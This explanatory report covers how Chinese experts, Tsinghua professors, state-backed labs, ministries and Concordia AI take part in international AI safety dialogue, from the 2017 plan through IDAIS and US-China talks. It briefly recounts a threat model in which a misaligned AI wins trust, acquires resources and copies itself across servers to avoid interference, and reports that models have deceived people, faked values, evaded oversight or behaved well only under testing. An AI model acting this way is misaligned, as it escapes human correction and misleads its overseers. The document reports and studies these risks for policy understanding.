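# Chinese scientists and institutions in international AI safety dialogue

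## How Chinese experts, institutions and the state are connected

International AI safety dialogue consists of meetings, joint statements and shared reports in which scientists, companies and governments from different countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. A fairly small group does most of the talking on the Chinese side: professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a few state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, think tanks that belong to government ministries, and a private organisation called Concordia AI. Most of them have some tie to the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. These ties vary a good deal in kind and strength, and they affect both what an expert can deliver in a meeting and how much of the Chinese system they can speak for.

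### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials represent their governments. In Track II dialogue, unofficial experts from different countries meet without the power to commit anyone. NCAFP's *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* quotes William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who described Track II as a way for non-officials to fill the gap in official dialogue. Track 1.5 is a hybrid in which officials attend in a private capacity or non-officials work under something close to government instructions. Many Chinese participants hold state jobs, so outsiders can find it hard to tell a Track II meeting from a Track 1.5 one. The best-known Track II series on severe AI risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023.

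Track 1 dialogue, between governments, has been far more intermittent. The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to restart talks. In September the two sides held a first AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations, as the commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed on a standing dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent*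 (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the communication channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as set for that month.

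Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ on how much technical expertise the American delegation had. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the talks drifted towards politics and trade. The Asia Society analysis describes both delegations as short of technical expertise. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, but the list in Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* also includes four bodies with real responsibilities for AI at home. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also had different aims. Beijing seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington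 approached them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

### The party-state bodies that matter for AI

Several agencies share responsibility for AI in China, which has no single AI ministry. Most answer to a Party commission as well as to the State Council, China's cabinet. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations. Ministries and regulators write nearly all the detailed rules, with direction and approval from the bodies above them. Each agency's goals for AI follow fairly closely from its main job.

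The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and it has led on China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. For most of the past five years its chief worry has been what officials call content security: it wanted to stop AI from upsetting the existing controls on online speech. More recently the CAC and the bodies under it, among them the standards committee TC260, have turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the loss of human control as well. The machinery for this partly exists already. Developers must assess their own generative AI services and register them, and Kwan Yee Ng of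 Concordia AI has pointed out that regulators could add, say, a test for help with biological weapons to the same procedure. (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, was speaking in 2024, when the required tests dealt mainly with social stability and data security.)

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. It focuses on growth, computing infrastructure and the spread of AI through industry, and runs the government's "AI+" programme for that purpose. After ChatGPT showed how far China lagged behind the United States, the top leadership apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this, but Sheehan infers it from conversations in China and from the order of signatures on major regulations, which the NDRC has signed second since mid-2023. He says he cannot tell how well the coordination works.

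The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI and technical standards. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its subordinate bodies, such as the think tank CAICT, do much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is going. It led the coordination of the 2017 national AI development plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and its expert committees wrote China's early AI ethics principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission and has had less to do with regulation. It still had a role abroad late that year, when Beijing sent one of its vice-ministers, the former AI scientist Wu Zhaohui, to the first AI Safety Summit in Britain.

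Foreigners usually meet the Ministry of Foreign Affairs first. It wants China to have a large say in global AI rules, preferably through the United Nations and China's own proposals, such as a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Its arms control department coordinates AI affairs within the ministry. But the ministry has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the agencies that regulate and build AI, and it relies on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua. Consistent with this, when a reporter asked in October 2026 when the new US-China AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokesperson suggested asking the competent Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

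The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, is much less visible. It takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, and its interest in AI concerns espionage and state security. The Ministry of Public Security polices domestic networks, and the armed forces follow AI through their own channel. Officials from these organisations seldom meet foreign AI researchers, but their view of a risk may matter more to the leadership than a diplomat's.

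Sheehan concludes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power in the Chinese system, while those with power often have neither the experience nor the wish to talk to outsiders. The Asia Society paper finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where the centre that knows most about testing AI models cannot regulate them. In China, the gap gives an opening to scientists outside the agencies with authority, because those agencies need people who understand the most capable systems and most of those people work elsewhere.

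### Universities, laboratories, think tanks and nonprofits

At public universities such as Tsinghua, Chinese law places the president under the leadership of the university's Party committee. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. The paper also describes academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, because they bring technical knowledge and foreign experience that officials lack. Their universities' ties to the Party therefore limit professors but also help them get a hearing from officials.

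The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory are newer institutions with state backing, but they have been led by scientists with careers outside government. Each anchors its city's AI industry, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, is a professor at Peking University. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI research at the online retailer JD.com.

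Ministry think tanks are part of the bureaucracy. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both MIIT institutes, provide research and technical services to the government that owns them. CCID also coordinates more than twenty industry bodies and does testing for the military industry. Staff at both institutes can be excellent engineers or economists, but the ministry has the final say on what they work on.

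Concordia AI calls itself a Beijing-based social enterprise, meaning a private organisation with a public purpose, and does not answer to a ministry or university. It is still not fully independent of the Party and the state. The Party's constitution calls for a Party branch in any workplace with three or more Party members, including private companies and social organisations, and a private body that wants to work with state laboratories needs their goodwill.

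Funding is harder to compare than appointments because public descriptions of these institutions include their sponsors more often than their budgets. MOST is a key funder of major national research projects. The state funds the universities, laboratories and ministry institutes, though through different budgets and with different conditions. A social enterprise has no such state funding to cover its costs.

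### Why "independent" and "official" are poor labels

Many of the individuals hold several kinds of post at once. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs a Beijing institute that tests AI models, sits on a national AI governance committee and served on a United Nations advisory body. Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, is both a dean at Tsinghua and chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, now leads a centre at Tsinghua that has held long-running AI talks with American think tanks, so describing her as an independent academic would leave out her government career.

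The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, laboratories and ministry think tanks, launched in February 2025 as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is not formally part of the government. Sheehan was told that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Singer and colleagues found its claim to government support credible but its exact relationship to the government unclear.

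Not every Chinese expert is a mouthpiece for the state. Experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages on instruction, but Logogram argues that they have considerable room to speak their minds while the leadership has not yet settled its own view. The leadership often has no settled view on the risks of advanced AI. None of the scientists prominent in the international dialogues has formal authority to negotiate.

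Organisations differ in how closely they are tied to the state. The scale below runs from the loosest ties to the closest, based on who oversees each organisation and who chooses its head.

| Place on the scale | Who stands above it | Who usually leads it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private organisation | No state parent, though Party rules and the law apply | Founders or owners | Concordia AI |
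| University centre | A public university and its Party committee | Professors, sometimes former officials | Tsinghua's AI policy and security centres |
| State-backed laboratory or institute | A national or city government, or a state academy | Scientists from universities or industry | Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Zeng Yi's Beijing institute |
| Ministry unit | A ministry | Managers whom the ministry appoints | CAICT, CCID |

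The order of the two middle rows is debatable, since a laboratory with a strong scientific director may have more freedom than a politically sensitive university centre. CnAISDA spans the lower three rows. Closeness to the state is a poor guide to influence. CCID, a ministry unit, had played only a minor role in international AI policy before it joined CnAISDA. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, has received a public letter of praise from Xi.

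### Anquan, frontier AI and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who writes it may mean either or both. In English, "AI safety" tends to suggest accidents and systems that escape control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and hostile states.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets long-term policy, adopted the goal 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Singer and colleagues translate this as "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". "AI security supervision" would be equally faithful, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* uses "security supervision" to describe the AI clause in the 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law. The context does not show which is meant, because official study materials class the issue under both public safety and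 national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, as Ng reported. Translating the phrase as "AI safety" may therefore lead English readers to think the goal is about preventing runaway AI, while "AI security" may obscure that the goal could include this. Some translators write "safety/security", which leaves both readings open.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as AI improves. There is no common threshold for which models count. A US executive order of June 2026 uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide, whereas two groups of Chinese scholars, in their drafts of a national AI law, proposed special requirements for systems above a certain size. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two governments to begin with basic terms such as this one,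 according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, also listed terminology among the practical subjects for the dialogue.

Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong*, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a person stays in charge and uses the system to cause harm, for instance by attacking a computer network or designing a weapon. Some people use the term more broadly. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, but he meant only that neural networks behave unpredictably. Governments that plan to warn each other of incidents need a more exact definition. In October 2026 the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian reported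 on the agenda for the November talks after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators and to leading Track II participants. Its report, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, put the question of which kinds of model behaviour should count as serious loss of control near the top of the agenda.

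## Chinese scientists enter the international discussion, 2017 to 2024

Chinese officials wrote about "controllable" AI years before the two governments tried to agree on what losing control of it would mean. In its national AI development plan of July 2017, the State Council mainly aimed to make the industry grow. It wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also promised to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

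### Safety language in Chinese documents, 2017 to 2021

The plan has a short passage on how to do this. Officials were to build an early-warning mechanism for AI security, develop tests and a shared testing platform, hold designers accountable and supervise how others applied their algorithms. They were to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The State Council also wanted China to study shared international problems such as "robot alienation", which it did not explain. Most of the dangers it listed were social, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy and threats to stability, which gives little reason to think "controllable" referred to machines escaping human control.

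Scientists were more explicit two years later. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released on 25 May 2019. The principles call for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They also call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the text, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019). Their endorsement committed them to little, since the text contains no tests, deadlines or penalties. TechNode considered it bland on the surface but still a contribution to the global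 discussion.

About three weeks later, a national expert committee published its own principles. The science ministry had set up the committee that February, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*. The committee wanted AI systems to become more transparent, reliable and controllable, and asked for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", as translated in AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). This request resembles the long-term clause in the Beijing principles but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Zeng's seat on the committee may explain the similarity. The committee also favoured international dialogue, provided that everyone respected each country's way of governing AI.

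In September 2021 the same committee, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, issued a longer set of ethical norms. The best-known line is "Ensure that AI is always under human control," as translated in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Singer and colleagues see the norms as the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policymaking. The line can also be read more narrowly, because it immediately follows a list of users' rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it or shut the system down at any time, and the public concerns that the committee said it had considered were privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

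Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics, and that it had previously issued only high-level principles. The norms were still weak as regulation because, as CSET points out, they include no means of enforcement and no punishments.

### The extinction statement and the *Science* article

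At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 370 people signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named three Chinese signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin, the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; his Tsinghua colleague Zhan Xianyuan; and Zeng Yi. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists a fourth, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

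These four were a tiny part of the total, and all were academics. Signing also committed them to little, since the statement contains no proposals and the Center kept it short to make such concerns easier to voice. Zeng went further. He also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from the American nonprofit MIRI, and he warned the UN Security Council about extinction in a briefing.

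A much more detailed paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), appeared in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting. It explained how people might lose control of AI and what governments and companies should do about it. *Science* published it the following May. Four of the 25 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Xue and Gao came to the subject from law and the social sciences, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

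The argument is that developers reward an AI system for results that only partly capture what they want, and the training data never covers every situation, so the finished system may pursue goals nobody intended. If it is capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself onto servers around the world to avoid interference. It might not need to do any of this, because companies, governments and armies may hand over important roles to machines that are faster and cheaper than people. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues thought that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, and that the worst outcome was human extinction.

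They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications then dealt with safety. They wanted governments to write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, and to give outside auditors full access to frontier models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system stays within acceptable risk. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary. Xue's committee had devoted one sentence to keeping AI under human control in 2021. He now endorsed a programme for doing so that would bind Chinese and American developers equally.

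Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), posted by its school of public policy a week after the article came out in *Science*, gives the English text with a Chinese translation under each paragraph. The translation keeps the warnings about extinction, automated warfare and pervasive surveillance. It omits two measures that the article says regulators should require, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but keeps the rest of the sentence that lists them. The reason is unclear. The translation is loose in other places too, and the missing words appear in the English directly above, which makes deliberate concealment less likely.

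### Bletchley Park from the Chinese side

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focusing mainly on risks from the most capable models. The British government considered it critical to invite China, and Singer and colleagues write that the decision caused significant controversy. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control. Sunak had said in a speech the week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

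China came to the summit with its own position, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced about two weeks earlier, on 18 October. In it, China supported human control of AI and testing according to the level of risk, which broadly fitted the British agenda. It also opposed exclusive groups that would hold back other countries' AI, called for a stronger voice for developing countries and favoured an international AI body under the United Nations. The objection to exclusive groups was clearly aimed at the United States, which was by then restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

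Wu Zhaohui, the science vice-minister, spoke at the opening session. He stressed human control and the representation of developing countries, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), so his remarks were close to the Initiative. The British list of participants also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the organisation's first report on Chinese safety work with other attendees.

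China signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also agreed to continue an inclusive global dialogue and research on frontier AI safety. The declaration went well beyond the national principles of 2019. The Chinese government had agreed to its wording, whereas an expert committee had issued the 2019 and 2021 texts. But the declaration did not require anyone to build or test models differently.

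Chinese officials continued to address AI safety after the summit. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross. In March China joined more than 120 countries in sponsoring the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had initiated and which included provisions on testing and on reporting misuse. Concordia AI thought the major powers' views on AI safety were converging, and cited the declaration and China's plans for talks with the United States as evidence. It also noted that China had announced no new project on the scale of the Initiative in the six months before Concordia's report.

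### Chinese roles in the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Each country that Britain had invited to the summit could nominate a member of the report's advisory panel. China nominated Zeng Yi, who was already on the panel for the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024).

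The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. Zeng was on the panel, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu was one of the industry reviewers. All four people had the same roles in Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition.

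In July 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer still held the United States' seat on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the British government's list of members. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed that edition, but no Chinese company did. Chinese scientists therefore had a more secure place in the project than the Chinese companies that build frontier models.

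Singer and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as overseen in part by three top Chinese scientists, which overstates their role, since Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the content. For the 2026 edition, panel members and senior advisers commented on a draft, and the writers used their comments where they saw fit. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as technical feedback only and add that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Ng, as one of about thirty writers, probably influenced the text more directly than the three professors did. China's nomination of Zeng shows that the Chinese government wanted a seat on the panel, but it does not commit the government to any of the report's findings, including those on loss of control.

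The state newspaper China Daily nonetheless highlighted the second edition's finding that China had produced 24.2 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. It also highlighted passages on a Chinese AI safety framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

### Technical research on frontier risks

Research papers give a better idea of how far interest had spread than statements and advisory posts, which involve a few senior people. Concordia AI counted Chinese researchers' papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024. The average rose from six a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 a month in the next six. The count includes preprints but covers only large models and AI models for science, so it leaves out a good deal of safety research on smaller systems.

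Alignment, the study of how to make AI act as people intend, was the most common subject. Some work dealt directly with the risks that worried the 2023 signatories. For example, researchers at Tianjin University built tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models, and a team from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied the misuse of AI in chemistry. Fewer researchers studied what happens inside frontier models.

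Concordia AI also identified 11 research groups behind a substantial share of the papers, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai. Its October 2023 list had 13. The number fell because Concordia AI now required each group to have a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers in the past year. Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua became one entry, and four joined, including a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

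These figures describe the field in the spring of 2024 and are weak evidence about its state today. Even for that period, they are easy to overinterpret, because research on large language models of every kind was growing rapidly and safety papers could more than double without taking up a larger share of Chinese researchers' time. Several industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security by then, but Concordia AI found that they focused mostly on content and data.

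### Whether foreign forums created the interest

The dates suggest that invitations from abroad were not what made the best-known scientists care about severe risks. Zeng's principles on AGI and superintelligence came four years before the extinction statement, and Xue's committee wrote its line on human control two years before Bletchley. Singer and colleagues, who draw on dozens of interviews, trace worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. They say the forums of 2023 "legitimized" AI safety as a possible policy priority, though it still ranked below economic growth.

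Chinese interest in AI safety before 2023 did not necessarily originate in China. When the Beijing principles came out, TechNode described them as the latest in a long list of such statements from around the world. TechNode later recalled that Zeng had co-written a 2020 article on overcoming barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics, so he was taking part in the international discussion well before the first summit.

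It is harder to tell what drew in the younger researchers who wrote most of the papers, because the paper counts can't be used to separate the effect of the Bletchley summit from that of ChatGPT. Output rose around the time of the summit, but ChatGPT had come out a year earlier and given everyone a much more capable kind of system to worry about. Many of the papers that appeared that winter must also have been under way before Wu gave his speech.

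The government had already committed to human control in the Initiative before the Bletchley summit opened. The summit probably helped scientists who wanted to discuss catastrophic risks within China by giving them more to cite than the voluntary principles available in 2019. After November 2023 they could cite a declaration that China had signed, and could add that Britain and the United States had just announced AI safety institutes while China had none. By June 2024 several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference were openly enthusiastic about a Chinese institute, and CnAISDA followed eight months later.

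## Tsinghua University

CnAISDA lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and Singer and colleagues regard the university as the network's intellectual and organisational centre. Tsinghua was prominent in the international discussion before China had a body like CnAISDA. Two of the four people who convened the first IDAIS meeting were Tsinghua professors, as were three of the four people working in China who co-wrote the *Science* article.

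Singer and colleagues attribute this to Tsinghua's standing in science and engineering, its connections to government decision-makers, and its history. American educators influenced the university from its founding, and it has maintained extensive partnerships abroad. The Yao Class, an undergraduate programme named after the computer scientist Andrew Yao, supplies people to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. Schwarzman College, where the policy scholar Xue Lan is dean, runs a master's programme in which about 80 per cent of the students come from outside China. Foreign organisers can therefore find several potential participants on one campus who have technical knowledge, access to officials and experience of working with foreigners.

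The effect has probably reinforced itself, since people who organize meetings tend to invite colleagues they know. It also means that a few senior people account for much of what foreigners hear from Tsinghua. The four who matter most here work in separate institutes on rather different problems.

### Andrew Yao

Yao, a native of Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and worked at several American universities before joining Tsinghua in 2004. He won the Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently they can do it. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its newer College of AI. He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped host CnAISDA's launch and an IDAIS meeting.

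He has used very strong language about AI inside China as well as abroad. Singer and colleagues report that in July 2024, at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a state-backed annual event in Shanghai, he warned that people had suddenly worked out how to make a new species "many, many, times more powerful than we are". He said the new species would certainly eliminate humanity if nobody acted, either because of the machines' nature or because malicious people used them.

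A year later, Yao gave a more technical reason in an interview for *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). He said that traditional algorithm design comes with theoretical guarantees and AI does not. Computer scientists can often prove that a conventional algorithm will give the right answer for every permitted input. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, which gets its behaviour from training, so developers have to rely on tests. Yao also said that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected, but he thought people everywhere could live better if safety governance was done well.

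Deception makes the lack of guarantees worse, because a model that behaves well only when being tested can pass the tests that developers use in place of proofs. In July 2025, Yao and other scientists warned in the IDAIS statement from Shanghai that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported models that deceived people to reach a goal, pretended to share human values or got around oversight.

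Yao mostly favours more safety research and international rules. His interest in the subject also predates IDAIS. In June 2023, four months before the first meeting, he held a public discussion of AI safety and alignment in Beijing with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who became one of his fellow conveners, as Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) records. (Yao Qizhi is his Chinese name.)

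### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. At the first IDAIS meeting, he said it was crucial for governments and AI companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research and engineering, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). He and his co-authors make a similar demand in their *Science* article.

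An undated outline of trends in large models from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, is much more optimistic in tone. It puts true general intelligence perhaps ten or even twenty years away, which is hard to reconcile with what Yao said in 2025. Its six development trends include agents that plan their own tasks, write code and work on the next version of themselves. In Beijing in March 2024, Zhang signed a statement in favour of prohibiting AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can expect a development and still want to forbid it, but the outline presents self-improvement as a stage in the technology's progress.

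### Xue Lan

Xue directs the Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on China's AI rules and studies those of other countries. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council. He was the lead drafter of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. Economists use the term for something that benefits everyone regardless of who pays, so each country usually spends too little on it.

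In an interview with *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, at the end of July 2026, Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, while the effects on society were only starting because people had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, translated the interview.

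The interviewer asked whether a pause in AI development could work. Xue did not answer yes or no, but described the case that worried him, in which AI repeatedly improves itself without human engineers and nobody can know how capable it will become. He said that stage "must be avoided". He was willing to think of AI as a partner but insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control of it.

Xue proposed institutional remedies. Lawmaking is slow because it has to be careful, and he thought AI gave societies far less time to adapt than earlier technologies had, so governments should prepare in advance. He argued that the United Nations, with 193 member states, had the legitimacy to set rules, and that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would help carry them out. He also said that society could not simply let the companies that build large models decide its direction. He did not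 explain how anyone would detect or stop a self-improving system.

Much of the interview is political. Asked what global AI governance revealed about Chinese Communists, Xue praised the Party's willingness to learn and Xi's foresight. He saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States for the time being. These remarks may reflect what Xue believes or what he had to say to be published in *People's Daily*, and the text alone does not show which. Either way, the editors printed a clear warning about self-improving AI for a domestic audience.

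Xue also works on much less political material. He and Zhang were on the expert committee that planned the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore that April. The contributors divided safety research into building systems that people can trust, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. Researchers from rival countries can agree on such a list fairly easily because it includes no call for governments to restrict their companies. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026 and updated the priorities to account for autonomous agents and growing misuse, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

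### Fu Ying

Fu was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of the Chinese foreign ministry and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In 2019 she led the development of a set of principles under which AI should be *anquan* and controllable. IDAIS lists her among its signers without an affiliation.

Fu argues that the rivalry between China and the United States is a large part of the danger because it stops the two countries from managing a risk they share. She made this argument in a February 2025 *South China Morning Post* article on the launch of CnAISDA, headlined "Cooperation for AI Safety Must Transcend Geopolitical Interference". At the Munich Security Conference a year later, she urged countries to cooperate on catastrophic risks from AI.

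Fu's best-known disagreement with a Western scientist was with Bengio, on a panel in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. They argued about open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and modify them. The BBC reported that Fu considered openness the most effective way to prevent harm, because more people could find and fix problems, and that she said the secrecy of the big American companies made people nervous. Bengio objected that criminals could use open models too, but conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT.

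Fu's position suited Chinese industry, since DeepSeek had just become famous with an open model, but her argument has some force. Outsiders can examine an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow, but the developer cannot recall the copies if those outsiders find something dangerous. The strength of her argument therefore depends a good deal on how capable the model is. Early inspection is worth more when the worst flaw is an embarrassing answer than when it is help with a biological weapon.

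### The Chinese part in IDAIS

Yao and Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting with Bengio and Russell in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, organises the series. *Noema*'s "AI Safety Is A Global Public Good" compares the series with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. *Noema* has an interest in the series, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped to host the Venice meeting.

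The table draws on IDAIS's lists of signers and, for the latest meeting, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signers from China included |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration and audits of powerful models, with shutdown if a model crosses a red line | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi |
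| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Zeng Yi, BAAI's chairman Huang Tiejun, the head of the developer Zhipu |
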